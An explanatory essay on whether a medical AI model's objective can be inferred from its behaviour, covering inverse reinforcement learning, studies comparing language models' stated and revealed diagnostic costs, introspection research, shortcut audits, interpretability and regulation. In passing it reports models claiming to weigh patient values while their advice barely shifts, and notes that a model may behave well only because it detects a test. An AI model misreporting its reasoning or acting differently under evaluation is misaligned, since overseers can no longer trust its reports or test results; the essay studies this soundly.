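Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a system's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and found that many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviours equally good.

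Ng and Russell suggest choosing, from the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, one under which that behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This narrows the options but may not pick out the right reward. Suppose a system gives the free intensive-care bed to patient B instead of patient A, and rewards can range from 0 to 1. The widest margin comes from a reward of 1 for choosing B and 0 for choosing A. That reward only restates the choice, so nobody could use it to predict what the system would do with a third patient.

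Watching the system in more situations helps, just as the case of patient C exposed the shortcut. If a system always makes the best choice for its reward, an observer who sees it in enough different environments can eventually work out how it ranks outcomes. Real systems don't meet this condition because they make mistakes.

### Goals and mistakes

Suppose the system gives the bed to A. It may be maximising expected QALYs but underestimating B's chance of survival with the bed. Or it may be choosing whoever is more likely to survive, in which case it has made no mistake.

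*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that we can't separate an agent's goals from its mistakes by its behaviour alone. The paper describes an agent as a reward plus a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including the agent's biases and errors. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. A system that gives the bed to B could be maximising QALYs competently. It could also be trying to minimise QALYs and always picking the worst option for that goal, or have no goal and be following a fixed rule. More observations don't help, because each explanation can fit everything the system does.

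An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner, and argue that this doesn't help either. Turning the competent maximiser of QALYs into the incompetent minimiser takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long. The explanation without a goal needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account of a person is longer, because it has to describe both their goals and their particular biases. (This part of the argument is less formal, and it depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which any given explanation is short.)

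Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer trying to infer human preferences has to add assumptions that observation can't supply. For example, we normally assume that people don't consistently do the opposite of what they want. The problem is less severe for trained models, because researchers can also examine or alter the network, as Højmark and colleagues did when they changed models' beliefs about graders.

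### The threshold for a diagnosis

A common assumption is that a decision-maker chooses the option with the lowest expected cost, given its beliefs. If so, an observer can infer a good deal about those costs from its choices.

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to diagnose a disease that the patient has with probability p. A false positive, which means diagnosing a healthy patient, costs c_FP. A false negative, which means missing the disease, costs c_FN. The expected costs are

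diagnosing: (1 − p) × c_FP

not diagnosing: p × c_FN

Diagnosing is cheaper when p × c_FN is greater than (1 − p) × c_FP, which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If missing the disease is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should diagnose anyone whose chance of having it is above 20%. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%. The two objectives lead to different diagnoses only for patients whose chance is between 10% and 20%. A hospital could test a system on thousands of patients outside that range and learn nothing about which objective fits it better.

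Different cases distinguish the two objectives if the doctor can also defer the decision and order more tests. Suppose a false positive has a loss of 1 and a deferral has a loss of 0.5. Deferring then has the lowest expected loss between 12.5% and 50% with a ratio of 4, and between 5.6% and 50% with a ratio of 9. Both objectives now lead to a deferral for a patient at 15%, so that case no longer distinguishes them, but a patient at 10% does because only the ratio of 9 leads to a deferral.

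An observer also needs to know the system's probability estimate. If the system diagnoses a patient whose true chance of having the disease is 15%, it may have a cost ratio of 9 and an accurate estimate, or a ratio of 4 and a mistaken estimate of 25%.

### Costs fitted to language models' diagnoses

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied this reasoning to language models. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's GPT-5, the last with both high and minimal reasoning, on four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants.

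For each patient, they asked the model for the probability of the disease. In a separate conversation, they asked whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. They treated being unable to decide as a deferral. They then looked for the costs that best explained the choices, assuming that the model picks each action with a probability proportional to

exp(−expected cost)

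This has the same form as the best policy under a penalised reward. It allows for some inconsistency, so one odd diagnosis doesn't rule out a set of costs. Multiplying every cost by ten would make the predicted choices more consistent without moving the threshold, so the researchers interpret only the ratios between costs.

They also asked each model directly for the costs, first in general and then for particular patients. The table shows how often the model's actual decision had the lowest expected cost, given its own probability and each set of costs.

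| | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Costs fitted to its choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

Compared with the fitted costs, the stated costs usually exaggerated how much worse a false negative is than a false positive. A hospital that relied on the stated costs would therefore expect the model to diagnose patients at lower probabilities than it does.

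This comparison somewhat favors the fitted costs over the models' own accounts, because the researchers chose the fitted costs to match these decisions. The prompt also asked what the relative costs "should be", rather than which costs the model was using. A doctor could sincerely say that missing heart disease is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and still diagnose more cautiously than that ratio implies. The mismatch shows that a model's stated priorities don't predict its decisions well, which matters to anyone relying on them, but it doesn't reliably test whether the model can describe how it decides.

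Deferrals also make the figures harder to interpret. Some models deferred on almost every patient in some tasks. A cost of zero for deferring would fit such a model almost perfectly, but we could learn very little from its choices about how it weighs false negatives against false positives. This may be why the fitted costs matched 98.6% of decisions by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on the diabetes task, while the general stated costs matched none.

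The method relies on the probabilities that the models report, so Yamin and colleagues tested the effect of small errors in them. Random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%, and averaging five answers instead of using one changed it by less than 2%. These results are reassuring about noise, but they don't rule out a model that consistently reports one probability and acts on another, like the system that believes 25% when the truth is 15%.

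### Telling a model which costs to use

If a model weighs costs when it decides, giving it new costs should change its decisions predictably. Yamin and colleagues put specific costs in the prompt and refitted the costs to the new decisions. The fitted ratios usually moved towards the requested ones, but often only part of the way, and sometimes they overshot or moved in the wrong direction. They landed close to the target most often for GPT-5 with high reasoning, moved the wrong way most often for DeepSeek-R1, and overshot most often for Llama.

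The fitted costs were still useful for prediction. The researchers used each model's original costs to predict how much its decisions would improve if it adopted the requested costs and kept its beliefs. These predictions correlated with the actual improvements at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs fitted after the new instructions, but this is a weaker test because those costs were fitted to the same decisions whose improvement was being predicted.

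Giving the models better probabilities had less predictable results. A system that stores its penalties separately from its beliefs should keep the same penalties when someone corrects a probability. Yamin and colleagues gave the models reference probabilities estimated from the data and calculated how much each model's decisions should improve. This time the correlation between calculated and actual improvement was −0.26. The models also became more decisive, as though the penalty for deferring had increased.

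The same thing happened when the prompt contained the model's own earlier estimate. The fitted costs changed considerably, and the new ones matched between 85% and 100% of decisions, depending on the model. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the match rose from 74.6% to 100%. Repeating the estimate should have made no difference if the model had already been weighing that probability against its costs. One explanation is that the models can do something like the cost calculation when the prompt includes a probability, but often don't otherwise. Another possibility is that the prompt simply encouraged them to commit to an answer.

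### Why a perfect fit can mislead

Even a 100% match wouldn't show that a model calculates expected costs. Suppose a disease is present in 5% of patients with none of its typical signs, 15% of those with one, and 40% of those with more. A system that diagnoses everyone with at least one sign would perfectly match any ratio of missed-case cost to false-alarm cost between about 5.7 and 19. A researcher might report a ratio of 9, although the system contains neither costs nor probabilities.

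Changing the facts would show whether a system follows this rule, as with the severity rule for the intensive-care bed. If one sign meant only a 2% chance of disease, a system that used a ratio of 9 would stop diagnosing patients with one sign, but a system that followed the rule would continue. Yamin and colleagues say that their method describes only observable behaviour, not the mechanisms that produce it.

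The costs in their study also aren't training objectives. The researchers either inferred them from the models' choices or wrote them into the prompts, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone trained GPT-5 to minimise them. The results are therefore evidence about whether a model acts as if it had consistent goals in a medical task, not about whether it computes the quantity its developer trained it to maximise.

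### What patients say they want

A patient may care more about comfort than about living longer, or the reverse. That preference changes how many QALYs a year in poor health is worth, so a system that weighed outcomes for that patient should sometimes change its advice.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received a cancer case and a cardiology case, with an added sentence in which the patient expressed a preference, for example about risk, cost or quality of life. Each model scored how aggressive its own recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

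In every case where the patient had expressed values, the models' output included a claim to have taken them into account. But the models' scores moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13–27% of the largest possible shift. (The paper also gives this as 3–7%, which doesn't fit its other figures.) Where Basu had predicted a direction, Gemini's scores moved that way 62.5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's always did. In a follow-up with GPT-5.2 on one case, requiring the model to list the patient's values before reasoning made the shift slightly smaller.

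A small shift isn't necessarily wrong, since some treatments are best for almost anyone, and Basu had no independent measure of how far each recommendation should have moved. The models produced the scores themselves, no clinician checked them, and the study covered only two cases. Its best-supported finding is that a model's statement that it has considered a patient's values doesn't show how much those values affected its advice.

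Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, inferred priorities from choices instead. They wrote 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each, and labelled which of four values each option promotes or violates: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. In one case, holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily promotes doing good and avoiding harm but violates autonomy and justice. A model that repeatedly picks options like this one gets a low weight for autonomy.

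Twelve models answered each of 50 dilemmas ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each one once. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the physicians. Most models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the dilemmas, even though their explanations usually mentioned values on both sides. Four models, including GPT-5.2, gave autonomy a weight of 6–13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

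These weights depend heavily on the labels. When other physicians relabelled the cases, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full ranking for only 2. The models' choices hadn't changed, so the new rankings came entirely from new judgements about what each option meant. This is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's point that inferring goals requires assumptions that the behaviour doesn't supply. (Which models were closest to the physicians changed much less.)

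Rewording a dilemma changed fewer than 9% of the models' decisions, while reversing the values at stake changed 23%, so the models were responding to the substance of the cases and not just to particular phrases. Chandak and colleagues leave open whether the models represent these values internally and whether such representations cause their decisions.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices imply. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the two in language models by asking about a general principle and then posing specific choices. For example, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether a self-driving car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians if it would then hit one person, or if it would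 hit two. Small changes to the prompt could often reverse a model's choice.

In some of their pairs, the two questions don't test the same preference. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and in the follow-up the model plays a character who chooses between two people. A model could treat the first as a question about human behaviour and the second as a matter of taste, so its answers could differ without contradicting each other.

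*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) raises a different objection, that the models in Gu and colleagues' study faced no consequences from their choices. In its own experiments, twenty models had to carry out the tasks they chose, and they had similar preferences, such as for explaining concepts and troubleshooting. By this standard, the medical studies don't measure revealed preferences either, because the patients were hypothetical and the choices had no consequences for the models or anyone else. It's unclear how much this matters for a model that can't tell a test case from a real patient.

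### Reporting weights that researchers chose

A model's account of itself is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer, so in *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) chose the answer themselves. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five features of the options. Each picks the option with the higher weighted total. If Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, he prefers a small flat with high ceilings to a large one with low ceilings, other things being equal.

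The researchers trained two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices and asked the model, in separate conversations, how heavily it was weighting each feature. The models couldn't look back at their choices to work out the answer, and they couldn't guess it from common sense because the weights were random.

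| Correlation of reported weights with the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, not trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers tested each model on characters whose weights it had never seen in training. The same training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues cite a best result of about 0.8 for people reporting their own weights.

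These results look much better than the self-reports in Yamin and colleagues' study, but the two studies measure accuracy differently. A correlation ignores scale, so a model that reported double its actual weights would still score a perfect 1. A model that used a cost ratio of 4 but reported 8 would state a diagnosis threshold of 11% instead of 20%, and its account would fail to match many of its decisions. Plunkett and colleagues also asked the models what weights they were using, which is more direct than asking what the costs should be.

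A model could give an accurate report without observing itself decide. As *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out, training on Macbeth's choices could also have taught the model a fact about Macbeth's preferences, which it recalls when asked. Its report could then stay the same even if later training changed how it decides. Plunkett and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such explanations.

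*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) used a similar experiment with fictional characters to estimate which parts of the network mattered for making a decision and which mattered for reporting the preference. These parts overlapped more in models whose reports were accurate. This suggests that accurate reports use some of the same parts of the network as the decisions, at least for simple weighted preferences, though two tasks can share parts of a network without one monitoring the other.

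Models without special training do badly on a more direct test. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) interfered with the internal computation of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guessing. Probes detected the same interference from the models' activations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so the activations contained information that the models didn't use in their answers. A model trained for the task detected new interference of the same kind almost perfectly.

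Training therefore seems able to improve self-reports, but it needs examples with known answers. Researchers have these when they choose the weights or cause the interference themselves, but not for whatever objective a language model learned in its ordinary training. Accurate reports about that objective would depend on the skill carrying over from examples with known answers. The improvement with the 100 new characters is encouraging, but those decisions also involved weighing five features, and Plunkett and colleagues didn't test any other kind of process.

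## What does knowing the objective entitle anyone to trust?

Knowing a model's training objective lets people judge what its developers were aiming for, but gives them little reason to trust any particular decision. They need tests that include cases where a shortcut would fail before they can trust the model's results, and they need to know how the model reached a decision before they can trust the reasons for it.

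### The objective, the results and the reasoning

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that people trust an AI system to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract, rather than trusting it in general. A hospital might trust its bed-allocation system to pick the patient who would gain the most QALYs, or to treat patients of different races equally. A system can fulfill one of these contracts without fulfilling the other.

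The paper describes two good sources of trust. Intrinsic trust arises when the user understands how the model decides and the process fits the user's own idea of good reasoning. People trust a doctor this way when she backs up her advice with respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from results, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. Extrinsic trust in a model is trust in the way someone has tested it.

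A stated objective is the developer's account of what the training was for, and it offers neither. Anyone who relies on it alone is trusting the developer, which the paper treats as trust between people. Even if the developer is honest and competent, the model may have learned a shortcut.

Trust can also be right by luck. The paper calls trust warranted only if it depends on the model's actual ability to keep the contract. Researchers could check this by measuring users' trust, making the model worse and measuring again. Suppose clinicians trust the bed system because they read in its brochure that it maximises QALYs. If a fault reversed the system's rankings, they would keep trusting it until someone noticed the results, because the brochure would not have changed. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, an international panel of experts agreed that only warranted trust in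 medical AI should be promoted.

The stated objective is more useful to people who want to criticise a system. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, give the example of a formula that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result if the patient was Black, because this brought the estimates closer to direct measurements. Major hospitals objected, partly because the adjustment could delay patients' eligibility for a transplant, and a national task force recommended a new formula without it. The critics could argue that closeness to the measurements was not the only thing that mattered, without having to show that the old formula failed at its objective.

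### An audit for shortcuts

Suppose the objective and a shortcut disagree on 2% of a ward's decisions, such as the choice between patients A and C. A model that follows the shortcut gets all of these wrong, but if it gets everything else right, it still scores 98%.

A model that fails only some of the separating cases is harder to catch. Let f be the share of separating cases that it gets wrong. The chance that it gets n of them right in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect test result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

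f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table compares a random sample of 1,000 decisions, about 20 of which are separating cases, with 300 cases that an auditor picked because the objective and the shortcut give different answers on them. The last column assumes the ward makes 10,000 decisions a year, of which 200 are separating cases.

| | Separating cases tested | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures | Wrong decisions a year at that rate |
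|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random decisions | about 20 | 14% | 28 |
| 300 targeted cases | 300 | 1% | 2 |

The auditor would have to check about 15,000 random decisions to find 300 separating cases. The random sample can also be misleading. 1,000 decisions without a mistake support the claim that the model's overall error rate is below 0.3%. That claim is true, but a model with an overall error rate of 0.3% could still fail about one in seven patients like those in the choice between A and C.

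For this reason, *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* recommends test sets designed for a single contract. Ideally, only a model able to keep the contract could pass. The 300 cases don't quite achieve this, because they exclude only the shortcuts the auditor thought of. The 1% also applies only to cases like the 300, so if the invented patients don't resemble real ones, the result would show little about how the model performs on the ward.

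The auditor also needs to know the right answers. For the bed, the answers depend on good survival estimates, and for sepsis nobody knows the best dose. An auditor can still change one fact, such as a patient's expected QALYs, and check whether the recommendation responds correctly. A language model that acts on beliefs about its grader may also behave well only because it detects the test.

A successful audit gives a doctor a reason to rely on the model for the kinds of patients it covered, but the doctor still can't tell which recommendations are the rare mistakes. Results broken down by type of patient help more than a single average. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* makes this point with a model that is right only half the time. If users know which cases it usually gets right, they can rely on it for those and ignore it for the rest.

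### Can reliability be enough?

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can be justified in believing the results of a model that nobody understands, as long as the process that produces them is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from checks against known answers, tests of whether the results are a quirk of the model's design, a record of successful use, and expert judgement. If this evidence supports a system for calculating chemotherapy doses, staff have good reason to believe that its next dose is right.

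They also doubt that explanations can justify trust in a model. A program that explains a model usually produces something like a heatmap or a decision tree, and the user then needs a reason to believe that this output matches the model. A further explanation of the output would need the same kind of support.

The history of medicine gives this view some support. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without knowing how it worked. A plausible theory, by contrast, harmed breast cancer patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

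Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that aspirin's mechanism stays constant, whereas a model can become unreliable. They imagine a model that diagnoses more serious cancer in patients from a district with a toxic factory. This is correct until the factory closes, after which the model may lead to surgery for tumours that would never have threatened the patient's health. The mistake is hard to see, because a patient who has had a harmless tumour removed looks like a patient who has been cured. They think only randomised trials could reveal the mistake.

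Reliable results don't settle what to do, as Durán and Jongsma themselves insist. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. The prediction supports both a doctor who gives antibiotics at once for safety and one who waits for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected.

A model's treatment recommendation may already depend on such a judgement without showing it. Véliz and colleagues write that when a model recommends chemotherapy, the doctor and patient can't tell whether the advice assumes that the patient would accept a lot of pain to live longer. Durán and Jongsma think the real problem is a lack of choice, and would have the system rank several treatments, with their risks, for the patient to discuss with a doctor. That would help, although the ranking still has to put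 one treatment first. Here the stated objective does bear on an individual decision, because a patient who learns that the ranking is meant to favour the longest life knows to ask which treatment would cause the least suffering.

### The case for models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models that people can understand from the start, such as a short list of rules or a formula with a few meaningful terms. She objects to the common alternative of training a second model to explain a black box. If the second model matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and users can't tell which.

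Even a perfect match can mislead, because the second model may reach the same answers in a different way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. An explanation of a hospital's bed system could similarly attribute a decision to a patient's age when the system based it on blood pressure.

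Rudin argues that, contrary to a common assumption, readable models are not generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age and laboratory results. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1%, and readable results helped her team correct errors in the data. She also reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 items incorrectly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

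Readable models can also reveal problems that ordinary tests miss. In hospital records, asthma can appear to protect people from dying of pneumonia, because doctors send patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A model trained on these records may rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, and it will pass a test on more records from the same hospital. A doctor who can read the model will see that asthma lowers the risk score and can ask why. The score may accurately predict what happens under usual care, but it becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who needs intensive care. The doctor therefore has to know what the score predicts as well as how the model calculates it.

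Rudin's argument is strongest for allocation scores and risk scores, which use a limited number of measurements. It is weaker for X-rays and free text, where she agrees that interpretability is harder to define but thinks developers can still build some in. When a readable model is less accurate, choosing it could lead to more deaths, or to fewer if doctors make better use of it. Finding out requires comparing patient outcomes when doctors use each model.

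### What clinicians did with the AI Clinician's advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive-care clinicians each decided how to treat four sepsis patients from hospital records. They had no advice for the first patient. For the other three, they saw recommendations from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, with more information each time. They were told that the tool recommended doses to "optimize mortality based on historical data". The researchers had picked moments when the tool's advice differed from what doctors most often did.

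All 24 had heard the same objective, but they used the advice in very different ways:

- Seven ignored it in every decision.
- Twelve "negotiated", for example by accepting the advice on vasopressors but not on fluids, or by giving the fluids first and waiting to see if they worked.
- Three either followed it completely or set it aside, depending on how sure they were.
- Two accepted at least part of it every time.

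Clinicians chose the same treatment as the system about 42% of the time with the advice and 33% of the time without it. The difference is small for a study of this size, and the unusual cases probably made agreement rarer than usual.

For one patient, the researchers added a chart of the five readings that seemed to matter most. Clinicians rated the advice as more useful with the chart than with text alone, by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, but they were no more likely to follow it. The chart was the kind of explanation Rudin warns about, because it came from separate models that the researchers had trained to predict which of the system's 750 states a patient belonged to. It could show why the system had grouped this patient with certain others, but not why it ranked one dose above another. One clinician went against the advice after wondering why low blood urea would be a reason to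 give fluids rather than vasopressors, which the chart could not explain.

For another patient, clinicians saw the scores the system uses to choose among five treatments, and how often doctors had used each one. One clinician asked whether a higher score meant that patients had had better outcomes, and decided to go with it. But the scores are predictions from past records, with the same problems of confounding and small numbers as the AI Clinician. Seeing the true basis of a recommendation doesn't justify trusting it if that basis is weak.

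Eleven of the clinicians wanted information that the system didn't have. Some would have gone to the bedside, raised the patient's legs to see whether more fluid was likely to help, or used an ultrasound scanner. Knowing a model's inputs is more useful here than knowing its objective, because a doctor who knows that the model can't use an ultrasound result has a good reason to override it.

Several clinicians said that evidence about outcomes would decide whether they trusted the tool, and some suggested a randomised trial. An interviewee in *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, which concerns the diagnosis of rare diseases, expected to trust AI as they would a new heart drug after a good trial. A trial of the AI Clinician would have to measure what happens when doctors receive its advice, which may differ from what happens when they follow it. The rebuilt system's policy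 had an estimated value of 83.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, but that figure is for patients who get the recommended doses, and nobody has estimated the value of accepting the recommended vasopressor but refusing the fluids.

### Clinicians use rules of thumb too

One could object that this holds models to a standard that doctors don't meet. The clinicians in the study didn't calculate anyone's chance of surviving 90 days. Many relied on the guideline for septic patients with low blood pressure, which is to give fluids first and vasopressors if fluids fail. Eight expected the AI to follow the same guideline. Doctors often can't say exactly why they made a decision, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the real ones. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors use MRI scanners they don't fully understand, and we still hold the doctors responsible for the results.

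The objection succeeds against the demand that a model calculate survival before a hospital may use it. A rule can meet a standard without calculating it, and a good rule is better than a calculation done badly. The model still needs an audit. Doctors' rules of thumb also fail for unusual patients, so it would be worth testing doctors too on separating cases, where the rule and the calculation give different answers.

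Other differences justify asking more of a model than of a doctor or an MRI scanner. A doctor who follows "fluids first" can notice that a patient's lungs are filling with fluid and stop. A model with frozen parameters can respond only to the inputs it has, in ways that training has already fixed. Doctors' habits also vary, so a colleague may catch a mistake, whereas every hospital that installs the same model gets the same shortcut. An MRI scanner only produces an image for the doctor to interpret, but a model can recommend giving up comfort for a longer life.

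### Reasons for the patient who doesn't get the bed

The case for explanations is different when a system refuses someone a scarce resource. A patient who doubts a recommended treatment can decline it or ask for a second opinion, but patient A, who loses the bed to B, can do neither. Telling A that the system is right 99% of the time doesn't explain why A lost the bed or show whether the decision was one of the mistakes.

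Suppose the hospital can say that A would gain 1.6 QALYs from the bed and B would gain 1.92. A's family can then dispute the decision. They might point out that someone entered the wrong blood pressure, and that A's chance of surviving without the bed is 0.6, not 0.7. That would raise A's gain to 2.4 and change the decision. They might also argue that QALYs are an unfair basis for choosing. A system that has learned only to rank B above A gives them nothing to check, and an explanation from a second model might describe a calculation that never took place.

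The hospital could instead give a more general justification, that it gives beds to those who would benefit most and that tests show the system identifies them well. This is a real reason, and it may satisfy someone who wants to know that the policy is fair, but it doesn't help someone who suspects a mistake in their own case. The charity PSC Support has welcomed proposals to let patients appeal against their priority for a liver and to give them a tool for calculating scores. Both would be much less useful if nobody could follow the calculation.

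For allocation, then, hospitals have good reason to prefer a calculation that people can inspect. They may lose little accuracy, because allocation scores usually depend on the kind of structured data on which Rudin expects readable models to do well.

### What the law asks developers to record

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical ones, to keep technical documentation. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include what the system "is designed to optimise for". According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, an amendment has moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

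This item puts the stated objective on record, which should make it easier for regulators to notice when a training signal differs from it. But a developer could truthfully write "expected QALYs gained" about a model that has learned a shortcut, because the item covers the design, not what the model computes. The Annex also requires records of testing, which could include a targeted audit. The documentation is mainly for regulators, so it won't usually help a patient or doctor with a particular decision.

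American law deals more directly with individual decisions. It exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but the condition is in the statute. A developer whose software fails the condition can still apply to sell it as a medical device, so the condition doesn't ban black boxes. Reviewing the basis also doesn't necessarily show a clinician what the model computed. A clinician might read a clear summary of the inputs, the general method and the test results, and agree with the recommendation on medical grounds, without learning whether the model reached it by a shortcut.

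### Labels for a model's values

Some researchers want clinical models to carry a label describing how they weigh competing values. Suppose a 60-year-old man has back pain. A hospital's model might recommend an MRI scan, which would rule out rare but serious conditions and earn the hospital money. An insurer's model might recommend waiting and physiotherapy, which costs less. Doctors could defend either recommendation, so the man may not realise that money has influenced the advice.

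The proposed label, Values In the Model, would have two parts. In the first, developers would disclose any viewpoint they had built in, such as a preference for cheaper care. The second would report the model's decisions on a library of test cases in which values conflict, such as whether to feed a young woman with anorexia by tube against her will. Clinicians split 47% to 53% on that case, and 14 language models also gave conflicting answers. Patients, doctors, insurers and others would answer the same cases, so the label could show, for example, that a model's decisions usually match the majority answer among insurers and contradict the majority answer among patients.

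Such a label could help a hospital choose between models, but only if it described the model as the hospital uses it. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, the case of a short but healthy 14-year-old boy whose parents want growth hormone for him. They told it to answer as his doctor, as his insurance company and as his parents. A single label for GPT-4 could not cover all three roles. The label would also depend on who decides which value each answer expresses, as the results did in Chandak and colleagues' study of medical dilemmas.

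Separating a model's predictions from its values would be more useful for an individual decision. Yu and colleagues recommend reviving this idea from medical decision analysis, which estimates the probability of each outcome and then asks how much the patient cares about it. Suppose treatment X offers a patient four more years of life, and treatment Y offers three and a half with milder side effects. If the system assumes that a year on either treatment is worth 0.9 of a healthy year, it will recommend X, by 3.6 QALYs to 3.15. But a patient who would rate a year on X at only 0.7 would get 2.8 QALYs from it and should choose Y, as should anyone whose weight for X is below about 0.79. If the system shows the years and the weights separately, the doctor can replace the assumed weight with the patient's own.
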